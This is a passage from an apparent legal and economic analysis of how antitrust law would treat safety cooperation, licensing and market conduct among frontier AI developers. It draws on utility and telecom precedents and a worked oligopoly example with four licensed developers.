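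The protection does not cover a restraint that the companies impose themselves. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington, D.C. who had refused to take new cases for poor defendants until the city raised their fees. The lawyers were free to campaign for a change in the law, but boycotting to get it was an illegal restraint of trade. Developers who jointly withheld their models until Congress passed a safety law would be in much the same position.

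Companies may therefore lobby together for a strict and lasting legal limit on AI, but they risk a lawsuit if they privately agree to a mild and temporary one. This difference is defensible because legislators answer to voters and can reject a request that serves only the companies, while people outside a private agreement have no say in it.

### Ways to permit safety cooperation

The FTC and the Justice Department could explain which agreements they consider legal. In December 2024 they withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which dated from 2000, without replacing them. By June 2026 they had opened a public inquiry into new guidelines. Felstead had argued in Lawfare in March that the guidelines should promise to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, asked the agencies for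 guidance on AI standards and safety testing, among other kinds of cooperation. Brookings' earlier article *With AI, we need both competition and safety* also called on both agencies to clarify the rules.

A company can also describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. The FTC issues similar advisory opinions. Both suit a testing programme with clear rules, although the department reviews only plans that companies have not yet carried out.

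Guidance or a letter from the agencies would not have stopped *Buist*, because neither binds private plaintiffs or state attorneys general. A judge might find the agencies' reasoning persuasive but could ignore it.

The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection. Under Section 708, the president or a delegated official can ask companies to form a voluntary agreement that serves the national defence, which the act defines to include protecting critical infrastructure. The attorney general must first consult the FTC's chair and find that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose. Companies that follow the approved terms then have a defence against antitrust suits, including private ones. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic.

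An agreement on testing models for their ability to attack power grids would fit Section 708 fairly well. A general slowdown would be harder to justify, because officials would have to explain why national defence required American developers to advance AI more slowly. The companies also cannot start the process on their own.

Congress could pass an antitrust exemption for AI. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that the senators' attempt had gained new significance during September's debate on AI safety. The attempt was probably linked to a proposal by Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat. No such exemption appears to have become law.

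The effect of an exemption would depend on its wording. A 2015 law let companies exchange information about cyber threats without antitrust liability, but it expressly excluded price fixing, boycotts and exchanges of information about future competitive plans. An AI exemption on that model would cover a warning about a dangerous capability but not a shared release schedule, so it would not allow the limits on progress that Amodei wants.

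| Route | Who must act | Protection from private suits | Could it cover an agreed slowdown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance | FTC and Justice Department | None | It could explain how the agencies would judge one |
| Business review letter | Justice Department, at a company's request | None | Unlikely |
| Joint research act | Companies, by notifying the government | Single instead of triple damages | No |
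| Defense Production Act | President or delegate, and attorney general | A defence for approved conduct | Only if national defence required it |
| Exemption | Congress | As wide as the text | If the text allowed it |
| Legal duty to pause | Congress | Strong, for conduct the law requires | Yes, without an agreement |

Felstead considers a legal duty the cleanest solution, because a company that obeys the law is not conspiring with its competitors. Some of the pending bills on model review would go some way toward creating such a duty, but in June he thought Congress was unlikely to act soon.

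### The dispute over an exemption

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson gave the first public sign of how the Trump administration might respond to Amodei. Speaking for himself three days after the essay, he said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that sought both regulation and an antitrust exemption, as Godoy (2026) reported in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He did not name Anthropic, but he thought the companies were asking for entry barriers that would protect them from challengers.

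Ferguson was right to worry about combining regulation with an exemption from competition law. Regulation can keep new rivals out, and an exemption can let the remaining firms stop competing with one another. Each is less dangerous alone, because newcomers can undercut a cartel and existing firms can still compete behind an entry barrier. His concern applies more to a waiver that covers the pace of development than to one limited to safety conversations. He may also be more open to guidance than to an exemption, since he voted against withdrawing the old guidelines in 2024.

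David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, had attacked Anthropic's wider policy in August, accusing Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue American driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*, answered that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. That is true, but an industry can thrive without being open to newcomers. Airliners, for example, sell well under strict safety rules, but two companies make most of the large ones.

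Anthropic denies that it wants protection from rivals. A post written on its behalf and archived by The Code says its proposals slow the largest developers and help smaller ones. The post cites California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported and which exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. The threshold does help start-ups, but a company that outgrew it would face the full burden just as it became a serious competitor.

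On the other side of politics, Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, oppose an exemption. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), they call the request a "ruse". They do not reject safety talks altogether, and suggest how to structure them until Washington has what they consider real leadership.

Most of the antitrust experts polled for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, and the most common answer favoured guidance instead. One warned that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards, but thought that prompt answers to requests for review letters might help. Another argued that *Professional Engineers* may prevent enforcers from accepting less competition in return for safety, and that doing so would lead to the same treatment for every other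 social goal. That expert still wanted guidance, because agencies can correct it more easily than Congress can amend a statute. Only one expert seemed ready to accept an exemption, and only as an alternative to guidance. The poll was small and anonymous, so it is better evidence of the arguments than of opinion among antitrust lawyers.

OpenAI wants consistent federal safety requirements but no longer seems to think cooperation depends on an exemption. Google and SpaceXAI have said less about the legal question, although their leaders welcomed Amodei's essay.

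The White House chose a voluntary accord, which six AI companies signed with Trump on 29 September. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". These commitments carry little antitrust risk because each company can hire auditors without asking what its competitors are doing. The president's support would not protect the companies if they used the accord to agree on a slowdown, just as government support did not protect the oil companies in 1940.

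Amodei has since put more weight on legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, proposes a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and give the government a way to pace frontier development. Anthropic has begun to follow parts of this plan on its own. A company that acts alone or obeys a statute faces little risk under Section 1, but Anthropic could lose customers to rivals that do not slow down until Congress passes such a law.

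## Telephone and electricity monopolies: antitrust where the state limits entry

Governments have protected electricity and telephone companies from competition for more than a century, usually because a second set of wires seemed wasteful. American courts have often had to decide what antitrust law can do about a firm with a protected market. Antitrust law has worked best where the government allowed rivals to enter and the firm kept them out. It has done little about high prices, and courts have deferred to regulators who were already dealing with the problem.

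### Otter Tail Power

Otter Tail Power sold electricity to homes and businesses in 465 of the 510 towns in its part of Minnesota and the Dakotas. Each town generally had room for only one local network, so suppliers competed for the right to serve the whole town. A town gave the company a franchise for 10 to 20 years. When the franchise expired, residents could vote to set up a municipal system.

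The new system still had to buy power and bring it to the town, and usually only Otter Tail had the lines. When Elbow Lake in Minnesota and Hankinson in North Dakota voted for municipal systems, Otter Tail refused to sell them power. It also refused to carry (or "wheel") power that other suppliers were willing to sell them. Elbow Lake built its own generating plant, while Hankinson gave up and renewed the franchise. Otter Tail also backed lawsuits against towns, because a town could not sell the bonds it needed while a suit threatened the bonds. Between 1945 and 1970, according to the judgment on FindLaw, 12 towns considered replacing the company and only three succeeded.

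In *Otter Tail Power Co. v. United States* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court held by four votes to three that the refusals violated Section 2 of the Sherman Act. Otter Tail had argued that it answered to the Federal Power Commission rather than to antitrust law. The commission could order two power systems to connect, and had done so for Elbow Lake, but it could not order wheeling, in which a utility carries power for others. Congress had considered requiring every utility to do this in 1935 but decided to rely on voluntary agreements. The majority concluded that the refusals were therefore ordinary business decisions, subject to antitrust law.

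The dissenters thought Congress had deliberately left utilities free to refuse. The commission also sided with the company, but this did not persuade the majority. A regulator's support for a protected firm may therefore matter less than the regulator's legal powers.

The remedy was fairly simple. The lower court ordered Otter Tail to sell and carry power at rates that covered its costs, on terms that the commission had to approve, so the judge did not have to work out a price.

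Otter Tail's franchises also expired, which gave each town a chance to change supplier. A fixed-term frontier AI licence, unlike a permanent one, could create similar competition if newcomers could apply when it ended.

### The breakup of AT&T

The Justice Department first tried to break up AT&T in 1949, when it sued to separate the telephone company from Western Electric, its equipment maker. The defense secretary later urged the attorney general to settle without separating the companies, writing that separation would be "contrary to the vital interests of the Nation". AT&T had drafted the letter, as Judge Harold Greene of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia recounted in *United States v. American Telephone & Telegraph Co.* (1982). The 1956 settlement let AT&T keep Western Electric but kept it out of new businesses, including computers.

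The department sued AT&T again in November 1974. The company provided most local telephone service, dominated long-distance calls and made its own equipment. The government accused it of using its local lines to hold back competitors in long-distance service and equipment. A long-distance company such as MCI needed those lines at both ends of a call, so AT&T could refuse to connect it or overcharge it.

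AT&T required customers who used another company's equipment to attach a protective device supplied by AT&T, arguing that the equipment could otherwise damage the network. Some independent experts agreed that protection was necessary. But the government produced evidence that AT&T required the device for equipment that probably could not cause damage, supplied it late and charged too much for it. AT&T did not require the device for identical equipment that it supplied itself. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) eventually let manufacturers have their equipment certified instead, and at trial AT&T could not prove that this had harmed the network. If licensed AI developers said that only their own tools were safe to connect to their models, a published test open to everyone would be a good way to check that claim.

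AT&T's main defence was that the FCC already supervised it. The company said FCC policy required similar prices across the country, so it had to stop newcomers from taking only the profitable routes. Suppose a call costs 5 cents a minute to carry between two big cities and 25 cents to a remote town, and AT&T charges 15 cents for both. A newcomer could offer the city route for 10 cents and take the customers whose payments kept the rural price down.

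Greene disagreed, ruling that telephone regulation was neither explicit nor pervasive enough to displace antitrust law. The FCC had never directly forbidden AT&T to charge different prices on different routes, and by the mid-1970s it was clearly promoting competition. Two former heads of the FCC bureau responsible for AT&T also testified that the commission had never been able to regulate the company effectively.

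In September 1981, after hearing the government's evidence, Greene refused to dismiss the case and wrote that AT&T now had to refute that evidence. The company agreed to a settlement in January 1982, so the court never reached a final verdict. On 1 January 1984 AT&T gave up its local telephone companies, which became seven regional companies.

### What made the breakup possible

The local networks could operate separately from the rest of AT&T. Once they belonged to other companies, their owners had no reason to favour AT&T's long-distance service or Western Electric's telephones. Greene preferred separation to a list of forbidden practices because AT&T had tended to switch to a new practice when regulators or courts stopped an old one. Enforcing such a list would also have required the court to build its own version of the FCC bureau that had failed.

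Competitors were also allowed to enter the markets that AT&T kept. The Federal Judicial Center's *The Breakup of "Ma Bell"* traces this to FCC decisions that let customers connect other companies' telephones (1968) and let MCI offer private lines between St. Louis and Chicago (1969). An appeals court opened ordinary long-distance calls to competition in 1977, against the FCC's wishes. AT&T still had about 77% of long-distance revenue in 1981, but Greene expected competitors to grow once they had equal access to local lines. If the law had reserved long-distance calls for AT&T, the breakup would have created a separate long-distance monopoly.

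The settlement also benefited AT&T, which kept Western Electric and Bell Laboratories, the company's research arm, and gained the right to sell computers. Many reporters considered the deal a victory for AT&T.

Other departments also opposed the Justice Department's case. The Defense Department claimed that a breakup would endanger military communications, and a task force from several departments asked President Reagan to drop the case. William Baxter, the head of the Antitrust Division, continued the case with the attorney general's support. A case against a licensed AI developer would probably meet similar objections, and the official in charge might not get the same support.

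After the breakup of AT&T, long-distance competition grew, but local telephone bills rose and customers reported worse service. Several of the regional companies created by the breakup later merged, and in 2005 one of them bought AT&T.

In 1998 the Pentagon took the opposite position, supporting the Justice Department's lawsuit to stop Lockheed Martin from buying Northrop Grumman. It had encouraged defence companies to combine as its budget shrank after the Cold War. The Justice Department argued that this merger would reduce competition in military aircraft and electronics, and the companies abandoned it that July. The Pentagon was the main customer for these products and would have paid any increase in price. Security officials who buy AI models may likewise want several suppliers, but officials who only have to prevent theft or misuse may prefer to watch fewer developers.

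### Verizon v. Trinko

Congress went further in the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which required the old local telephone monopolies to rent parts of their networks to competitors. In New York, Verizon's competitors needed access to its ordering system to fill their customers' orders, and in late 1999 they complained that many orders were going unfilled.

The regulators acted quickly. Verizon paid $3 million to the US Treasury under a settlement with the FCC and became liable for $10 million to its competitors under orders from New York's regulator. It also had to report its performance regularly. The day after the FCC settlement, a law firm that bought its telephone service from AT&T filed an antitrust class action against Verizon.

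In *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004), all nine U.S. Supreme Court justices agreed that the antitrust claim against Verizon should fail. Six decided that Verizon had not broken antitrust law even if the accusations were true. The other three thought any claim belonged to AT&T, not to the AT&T customer that sued.

The majority started from the rule that a company may usually choose whom to deal with. Forced sharing can discourage both the owner and its competitors from investing, and it makes judges set prices. The court had allowed few exceptions, and the leading one came from a 1985 case in which the owner of three ski mountains at Aspen ended a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. It refused to sell tickets to its competitor even at the full retail price. Giving up those sales suggested that it wanted to weaken the competitor.

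Verizon had never chosen to rent out the parts of its network at issue, so its reluctance was little evidence of its motives. Otter Tail, by contrast, already carried power for some customers and refused others. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required Verizon to share its network, but failing to do so did not automatically violate the Sherman Act.

The majority then declined to create a new exception, partly because the regulators were doing their job and an antitrust suit would have added little to their penalties. A suit would also have required judges to settle a constant stream of technical disputes, and they might have punished honest mistakes as attempts to exclude competitors.

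The law firm had also relied on the "essential facilities" doctrine, under which some lower courts had made monopolists share facilities that competitors could not do without. The Supreme Court said that it had never recognised the doctrine and that the doctrine had no purpose where an agency could already order access.

Verizon's deputy general counsel, who had worked on the case, later told Congress that the result did not depend on regulation. The opinion partly supports him, because the majority discussed the regulators only after finding that no existing exception applied. Regulation mattered more to its refusal to create a new exception. A competitor whose facts resembled those in Otter Tail would therefore have a better chance against a regulated firm than a competitor that needed a court to extend the law.

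### High prices

*Trinko* also explains why American law lets a company with a lawful monopoly charge monopoly prices. According to the opinion, the chance to do so, "at least for a short period", encourages companies to take risks and innovate.

This reasoning fits a licensed market badly. Suppose a developer spends $20 a month to serve a customer and charges $60. In an open market, another firm could offer a similar model for $40. If the law keeps that firm out, the price can stay at $60 for as long as the licence lasts. Part of that price then rewards the developer for holding a licence, and the high price cannot attract competitors who lack one. The American rule still applies, because keeping prices high does not itself exclude competitors.

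Congress or a regulator can limit prices directly, but doing so can reduce antitrust damages. Since 1922 the Supreme Court has barred private plaintiffs from recovering triple damages on a claim that a rate properly filed with a federal regulator was too high. The government can still sue over an agreement that produced the rate. If an AI licence required developers to file their prices, customers might therefore lose the right to damages even if the developers had fixed those prices together.

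European authorities can challenge an unfair price itself, and the Court of Justice set out the usual test in a 1978 case about bananas. An authority first asks whether the gap between price and cost is excessive, then whether the price is unfair, either in itself or compared with competing products. The European Commission lost that part of the banana case because it had not properly examined the seller's costs.

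Excessive-pricing cases are slow even for simple products. In 2016 the CMA fined Pfizer and the drug company Flynn after the price of an old epilepsy medicine rose by as much as 2,600%. A tribunal set aside the finding of abuse in 2018. The CMA issued a new decision in 2022, and in 2024 the tribunal concluded that both companies had charged unfair prices. Judging the price of an AI model would be harder, because an authority would have to decide how much of the cost of training, failed experiments and idle chips to assign to each product. By the time it finished, the developer would have replaced the model several times.

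### How regulation can displace an antitrust claim

A US judge would first check what the licensing law says about antitrust. Congress can exempt licensed firms, or it can preserve antitrust claims, as it did in the Telecommunications Act of 1996. Without that act's clause preserving claims, Verizon might have been entirely immune from antitrust suits. If Congress does neither, the judge has to decide whether antitrust law and the licensing rules can work together.

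The main modern case on that question is *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007). Sixty investors sued ten investment banks that had sold shares in several hundred technology companies during the dot-com boom. According to the judgment on FindLaw, they accused the banks of agreeing to sell popular new shares only to investors who accepted conditions such as buying more of the same shares later at higher prices.

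The Supreme Court considered four things:

- whether the conduct lay at the centre of what securities law regulates;
- whether the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had the power to supervise it;
- whether the SEC used that power;
- whether antitrust suits would seriously conflict with the SEC's rules.

The first three were easy to show. The investors argued that there could be no conflict, because the SEC also disapproved of what the banks had done. The court accepted that the SEC disapproved but still dismissed the case. A bank could ask an investor how many shares it hoped to hold in three to six months, but not how many it would buy immediately after the sale. Juries might disagree about whether the same conversation was legal, and banks that feared triple damages would then avoid useful conversations that the SEC allowed.

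The court also saw little need for antitrust suits because the SEC enforced its own rules, investors could recover damages under securities law, and Congress had told the SEC to consider competition. But the court did not decide whether banks that divided the market would also be immune.

Justice Clarence Thomas dissented because the securities laws preserve "any and all" other legal remedies. The majority did not think such general wording protected every antitrust claim. A licensing law would therefore need to mention antitrust by name to be sure of preserving those claims.

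*Billing* protects more conduct than *Trinko*. Under *Billing*, a court dismisses the claim if regulation displaces antitrust law, even if the conduct would otherwise be illegal. Under *Trinko*, where Congress has preserved antitrust law, the plaintiff can continue but has to prove an ordinary antitrust violation, and the judge may treat an active regulator as a reason not to expand antitrust liability. A plaintiff who wins may still not get the order it wants, because courts avoid remedies that require them to supervise a company's daily business.

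AI developers licensed by a US state would be immune from antitrust law only if the state had clearly adopted a policy of replacing competition with regulation and actively supervised them. Greene rejected a version of this immunity defence in the AT&T case. In 2015 the Supreme Court also refused immunity to a North Carolina dental board that had told other businesses to stop whitening teeth. Most of the board's members were practising dentists, and the state had not supervised the decision. A state AI board run by employees of the licensed developers could also be refused immunity if the state did not supervise its decisions.

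### Deutsche Telekom and Ladbroke

European courts give competition law a larger role alongside regulation. Deutsche Telekom owned the lines into German homes, rented them to competitors and also sold telephone service to the public. The European Commission fined it €12.6 million in 2003 for a margin squeeze, which means leaving too small a gap between its wholesale and retail prices for a competitor to survive.

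For example, if Deutsche Telekom charged competitors €10 a month for a line and its own customers €12 for the finished service, a competitor that matched the €12 price and spent €3 serving each customer would lose €1 a month per customer, even if it was as efficient as Deutsche Telekom.

Deutsche Telekom argued that the German regulator had capped or approved its prices, according to Jones Day's *Antitrust Alert* (2010). A lower EU court rejected this defence in 2008 because the company could have reduced the squeeze without exceeding the regulator's price ceiling (press release reproduced in *Uitspraak Gerecht van Eerste Aanleg in de zaak Deutsche Telekom*). The Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the fine in 2010, even though the regulator had set the wholesale charges. The European Commission (2010) welcomed the ruling as confirmation that a regulator's decisions do not shield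 a dominant company.

O'Donoghue, a competition barrister, thought the lower court's ruling unfair because Germany had not aligned wholesale and retail prices as the law required. His criticism has some force. If the regulator fixed the wholesale price, Deutsche Telekom could end the squeeze only by charging its own customers more. But the company could have done so, and by not raising its retail prices it kept competitors out.

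An American court would probably have dismissed the case. In 2009 the US Supreme Court rejected a similar claim by internet providers against AT&T's telephone business. The Court held that a company with no antitrust duty to sell to its competitors does not violate the Sherman Act by leaving them too little margin, unless its retail prices are illegally low.

European law excuses conduct that the state requires. *Ladbroke*, decided by the Court of Justice in 1997, arose from a British bookmaker's complaint about the French monopoly on betting away from racecourses. The court held that the rules on agreements and dominance cover only what companies do on their own initiative. The rules apply if national law leaves a company free to behave competitively, but not if it requires the conduct or removes all possibility of competition.

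If a government forbade an AI developer to sell to foreign customers and one of them complained, the developer could therefore rely on *Ladbroke*, but not if the government had only encouraged the restriction. However, in a 2003 case about Italian match manufacturers, the Court of Justice held that a national competition authority must disregard a national law that requires companies to break EU competition rules. The authority cannot fine companies for having obeyed the law before its decision, but it can penalise them if they continue afterwards.

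### Bronner and Android Auto

The publisher Oscar Bronner wanted his small Austrian newspaper, *Der Standard*, to use the home-delivery network of a much larger competitor, Mediaprint. In 1998 the Court of Justice ruled that Mediaprint's refusal would be an abuse only if it was likely to eliminate all competition from Bronner's paper, Mediaprint had no objective justification for it, and Bronner had no real alternative to the network. Bronner could use the post, shops and kiosks. He would also have had to show that a second delivery network would be unprofitable even for a newspaper as large as Mediaprint's, not just for one as small as his own.

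The court also considered whether technical, legal or economic obstacles prevented a publisher from building another network. A ban on unlicensed development would be a clear legal obstacle. But a software company refused by one developer would still have to explain why it could not buy from another licensed developer.

In its Android Auto judgment of February 2025, the Court of Justice relaxed this test for platforms opened to other companies. The Commission's WhatsApp order appears to rely on that judgment. The case concerned JuicePass, a car-charging app from the Italian energy company Enel X. Italy's competition authority had fined Google more than €102 million for keeping the app off car screens, according to SCL's *CJEU rules that a dominant undertaking's refusal* (2025). An Italian appeal court later upheld the authority's decision, according to Conventus Law's *Italy: the Administrative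 Court of Appeal has confirmed the AGCM's decision*.

According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *A refusal by an undertaking in a dominant position* (2025), Google could refuse access on security grounds, or if it had no software template for that kind of app and could not technically create one. Otherwise, according to Tech Monitor, it had to build a template within a reasonable time. For a frontier developer, the equivalent of building a template might be adding filters or checking the customer. A court could accept that a model was too dangerous to sell without safeguards and still ask why the developer had not offered it with them.

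### Which features of an AI licence would matter

These cases suggest how a US court would treat a claim against a licensed developer.

| Feature | Helps the claim | Hurts the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing law | It expressly preserves antitrust law | It exempts licensed developers, or does not mention antitrust |
| Regulator's powers | Safety testing only | Prices, access and competition too |
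| Regulator's record | It rarely acts on complaints | It investigates and imposes penalties |
| Source of the restriction | The developer chose it | The licence required it |
| Past sales | The developer sold the same service to others | It never offered the service |
| Order requested | Simple, or with terms a regulator can approve | Detailed supervision by the court |

A licence that covered only safety would probably leave developers open to antitrust suits over price fixing and market division. A regulator that tests models for dangerous abilities has no reason to set their prices, so a suit over prices would not interfere with its work. The voluntary US framework of 2026 is an even weaker basis for immunity, because an executive order cannot repeal the Sherman Act.

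A refusal to supply a model is more likely to escape antitrust law. A safety regulator would decide who may use a dangerous model, and a court would hesitate to order a sale that the regulator might consider unsafe. Secret rules would make this worse, because a judge could not easily tell whether the developer had obeyed the rules or used them as an excuse. In the EU, the developer would have to show that the rules left it no choice or that security grounds justified the refusal.

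Congress could avoid much of the uncertainty about whether antitrust law applies to licensed developers by copying the sentence in the 1996 telephone law that preserved antitrust claims. Under *Trinko*, that sentence preserved existing claims but did not create new ones. If Congress wanted licensed developers to supply competitors or keep prices down, it would have to write those duties into the licence and give a regulator the staff to enforce them.

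## A worked example: a market with four licensed developers

Suppose a country licenses four companies to sell frontier AI and refuses all other applicants. No government has done this, and the figures are hypothetical. They help separate the harm competition law could prevent from the harm caused by the licence itself.

### Prices with ten, four and three developers

To study markets with few sellers, economists often use a model that the French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot published in 1838. Each firm chooses how much to sell, taking the others' sales as given, and the price is whatever makes customers buy the total amount offered. In this example, the four developers sell the same service. The price *P* is 100 minus total sales, and each unit costs 20 to supply.

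If a developer sells *q* units and its rivals together sell *R*, the price is 100 − *R* − *q*, so the developer earns (80 − *R* − *q*) × *q*. This is highest when *q* = (80 − *R*)/2. With *n* identical developers, *R* is (*n* − 1) × *q*, so each sells 80/(*n* + 1) units. Subtracting their total sales, 80*n*/(*n* + 1), from 100 gives the price:

*P* = (100 + 20*n*)/(*n* + 1)

| Developers | Price | Total sales | Profit of each, before training costs |
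|---|---|---|---|
| Ten | 27.3 | 72.7 | 53 |
| Four | 36 | 64 | 256 |
| Three | 40 | 60 | 400 |
| Four acting as one | 60 | 40 | 400 |

Competition law may prevent the price from rising from 36 to 40 or 60, but it cannot lower the price to 27.3, because that would take six more developers and they have no licences. The harm it may prevent is larger in this example, since a perfect cartel would add 24 to the price, while the absence of the six developers adds about 9.

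The licence may not cause even that 9, because the model leaves out the cost of training. Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued in *Market concentration implications of foundation models* that the fixed cost of training pushes the market for the most advanced models towards concentration. Suppose training costs each developer 200. A fifth developer would earn 178 before that cost and so lose money. An open market would therefore also have only four developers, and the licence would not change the price. If training costs 50, an open market could support ten developers, and the licence would add the full 9 to the price.

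The Cournot model also leaves out differences in what frontier models can do, which customers may care about more than price. It assumes that developers choose how much to sell, but they set prices directly. If they sold identical services and had unlimited computing power, two developers would be enough to push the price down to cost, because either could take the whole market by charging slightly less. The Cournot model fits better when capacity is scarce, as computing power for AI has been.

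### A merger of two developers

US agencies measure market concentration with the HHI, which is the sum of the squares of all the firms' market shares in percent. Four firms with 25% each give 4 × 25² = 2,500. If two of them merge, the HHI rises to 50² + 25² + 25² = 3,750. This assumes the merged firm keeps all its customers. In the Cournot model it would end up with a third of the market, but the agencies use shares from before the merger.

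Under *Guideline 1* of the Department of Justice's 2023 merger guidelines, the agencies presume a merger is illegal if it leaves the index above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100. This merger would raise it by 1,250. The agencies also presume harm if the index rises by more than 100 and the merged firm has more than 30% of the market. Here the firm would have 50%.

The Trump administration has said it will keep using these guidelines, according to *The Structure of Merger Law* (Hovenkamp, 2025). Returning to the previous version would make no difference here, because its thresholds were an index of 2,500 and an increase of 200 (Paul, Weiss, *DOJ and FTC Issue Final 2023 Merger Guidelines*). *The Structural Presumption* (Wohlleben, 2025) found with simulated mergers that the 2023 thresholds miss fewer harmful deals but flag many more harmless ones. That criticism matters mainly for deals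 near the thresholds.

The developers could try to rebut the presumption by promising lower costs. Mergers can reduce costs or improve products, and finance chiefs name savings as a motive in nearly 90% of cases, according to *Antitrust and Mergers* (Hovenkamp, 2026). But here the merged firm would have to cut its unit cost from 20 to 4 to keep the price at 36. If its unit cost is *c* and its two rivals' unit costs stay at 20, the price is (140 + *c*)/4, which equals 36 only when *c* is 4.

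On these figures, the two firms would have no financial reason to merge. Together they would earn 400 after the merger, down from 512, because the merged firm would sell less than the two did separately and its rivals would sell more. The merger would be profitable if it cut the merged firm's unit cost from 20 to 16, although customers would then still pay 39. It would also be profitable if training cost each developer more than 112, because the merged firm could train one model instead of two.

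Mobile phone networks are a useful comparison because operators need government licences to use radio spectrum. In 2019 the US Justice Department let T-Mobile buy Sprint, one of four national networks, on condition that the satellite television company Dish became the new fourth. But in 2025 Dish's owner agreed to sell much of its spectrum and rely on other companies' networks. In December 2024 the UK's CMA approved a merger between Vodafone and Three, which reduced the number of networks there from four to three, in return for promises to invest and temporary limits on some prices. Licensed AI developers could win approval for a merger in a similar way, especially if they promised to spend more on safety.

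Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026) reports that US agencies have become more willing to settle merger cases, sometimes in return for promises about future conduct. A Supreme Court decision has also left the FTC as beholden to the White House as the Justice Department is, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities*. A president who had chosen the four developers could therefore influence both federal enforcers, though state attorneys general and customers could still sue.

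The European Commission could review the deal if the developers had enough sales in Europe. The Commission's draft merger guidelines of April 2026 would leave the legal test unchanged, according to Goodwin. The British authority could also review the deal, but it now generally waits to see what other authorities do about deals in global markets.

The draft EU guidelines could make it easier for a licensed developer to buy a small research company. They contain an "innovation shield", under which such purchases would not normally raise concerns. The shield excludes the largest firm in the market and any gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act. With four equal developers, none is clearly the largest, so a developer that was not a gatekeeper might be able to use the shield to buy a promising unlicensed team.

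If two of the four developers proposed to merge, the best remedy would be to prohibit the merger, because any newcomer that bought part of the merged firm would need a licence.

### An exclusive cloud contract

Suppose a large cloud provider promises its scarcest chips to one licensed developer, and the other three have to use more expensive computing, which raises their unit cost from 20 to 24. The price rises to 38.4. This increase is more than half as large as the one the merger would cause. Even without any savings, the favoured developer's profit grows from 256 to 339, while each of its rivals earns 207.

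All three legal systems can apply to such a contract, but a plaintiff or authority would have to show that it closed off enough of the market. American courts usually require about 40% or more. If the provider had 30% of the suitable chips, the case would be weak, because the other developers could still buy from its competitors. In the EU and the UK, a developer with a 25% market share would be under the 30% limit for exempt contracts, but Amazon or Microsoft might exceed it in cloud computing.

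The usual remedy would be to end or shorten the exclusivity. This would help only if the provider then had chips to sell. An authority could forbid the provider from favouring one developer, but it would have to check how the provider shared out capacity during a shortage.

Rules made in advance could be more useful. According to Goodwin, the Commission is examining whether the Digital Markets Act's duty to make products work together could extend to cloud services. The voluntary changes the CMA accepted from Amazon and Microsoft do not cover access to chips.

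### A refusal to supply a competing application

Suppose one of the four developers sells a coding assistant and stops supplying its model to a software company that sells a competing assistant. In the United States, the software company would have to show that the developer had monopoly power, and a 25% share is far too low. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, also expect plaintiffs in AI cases to struggle because of rulings such as *Trinko*.

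European and British law is broader, but it still requires dominance. The European Commission could order Meta to reopen WhatsApp because Meta appeared to dominate consumer messaging. Under the Commission's 2008 guidance, dominance is unlikely below a 40% market share. Four equal developers would each have 25%, and the software company could turn to the other three.

If an authority did establish dominance, it could order the developer to resume supply and enforce the order with daily penalties. For example, Meta faces daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover if it disobeys the WhatsApp order, according to the European Commission.

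The outcome would change if the four developers agreed to refuse the software company. Such a boycott can violate the rules on agreements in all three systems, even if no developer is dominant.

### A high price

When the four developers compete normally, customers pay 36 for something that costs 20 to supply. American law does not treat this as a violation. EU and UK law forbid unfair prices only when dominant firms charge them, and none of these developers is dominant on its own.

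European law also recognises collective dominance, in which several independent firms together hold a dominant position. An EU court set out the main conditions in a 2002 case about package holidays. The firms must be able to observe one another's behaviour and punish any firm that departs from their common policy, and customers and other competitors must be unable to undermine that policy. A licence that excludes newcomers would help to meet the last condition. But the firms must also be acting together in some sense, and at a price of 36 they are still competing. No authority appears to have won an excessive-pricing case against AI developers or any comparable group of technology companies.

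The fair price would also depend on training costs. At a price of 36, each developer makes no profit if it spent 256 on training, and a profit of 206 if it spent 50. An authority would need reliable figures on these costs, and most of those figures would come from the developers themselves.

The CMA could in principle give strategic market status to a licensed developer with 25% of the market, because the test has no fixed market share threshold. It could then set rules on fair terms. The licence would make it easier to show that the developer's market power was entrenched.

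### Matching prices without an agreement

The four developers could reach a price of 60 without communicating. Suppose each sells 10 units at that price and earns 400. A developer that raised its sales to 25 would earn 625 until the others noticed. If they then returned to normal competition, it would earn 256 in each later period instead of 400. These losses would wipe out its extra 225 within two periods, so it has good reason not to raise its sales.

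With ten developers, the same restraint is harder to maintain. Each would earn 160 at a price of 60 but could earn 484 by abandoning the restraint. After that, it would earn only 107 less each period than if all had kept to it, so the extra profit would take about three periods to disappear. New firms would also want to enter at a price of 60. Licensing only four developers therefore makes the restraint easier to maintain, because it keeps the group small and keeps others out.

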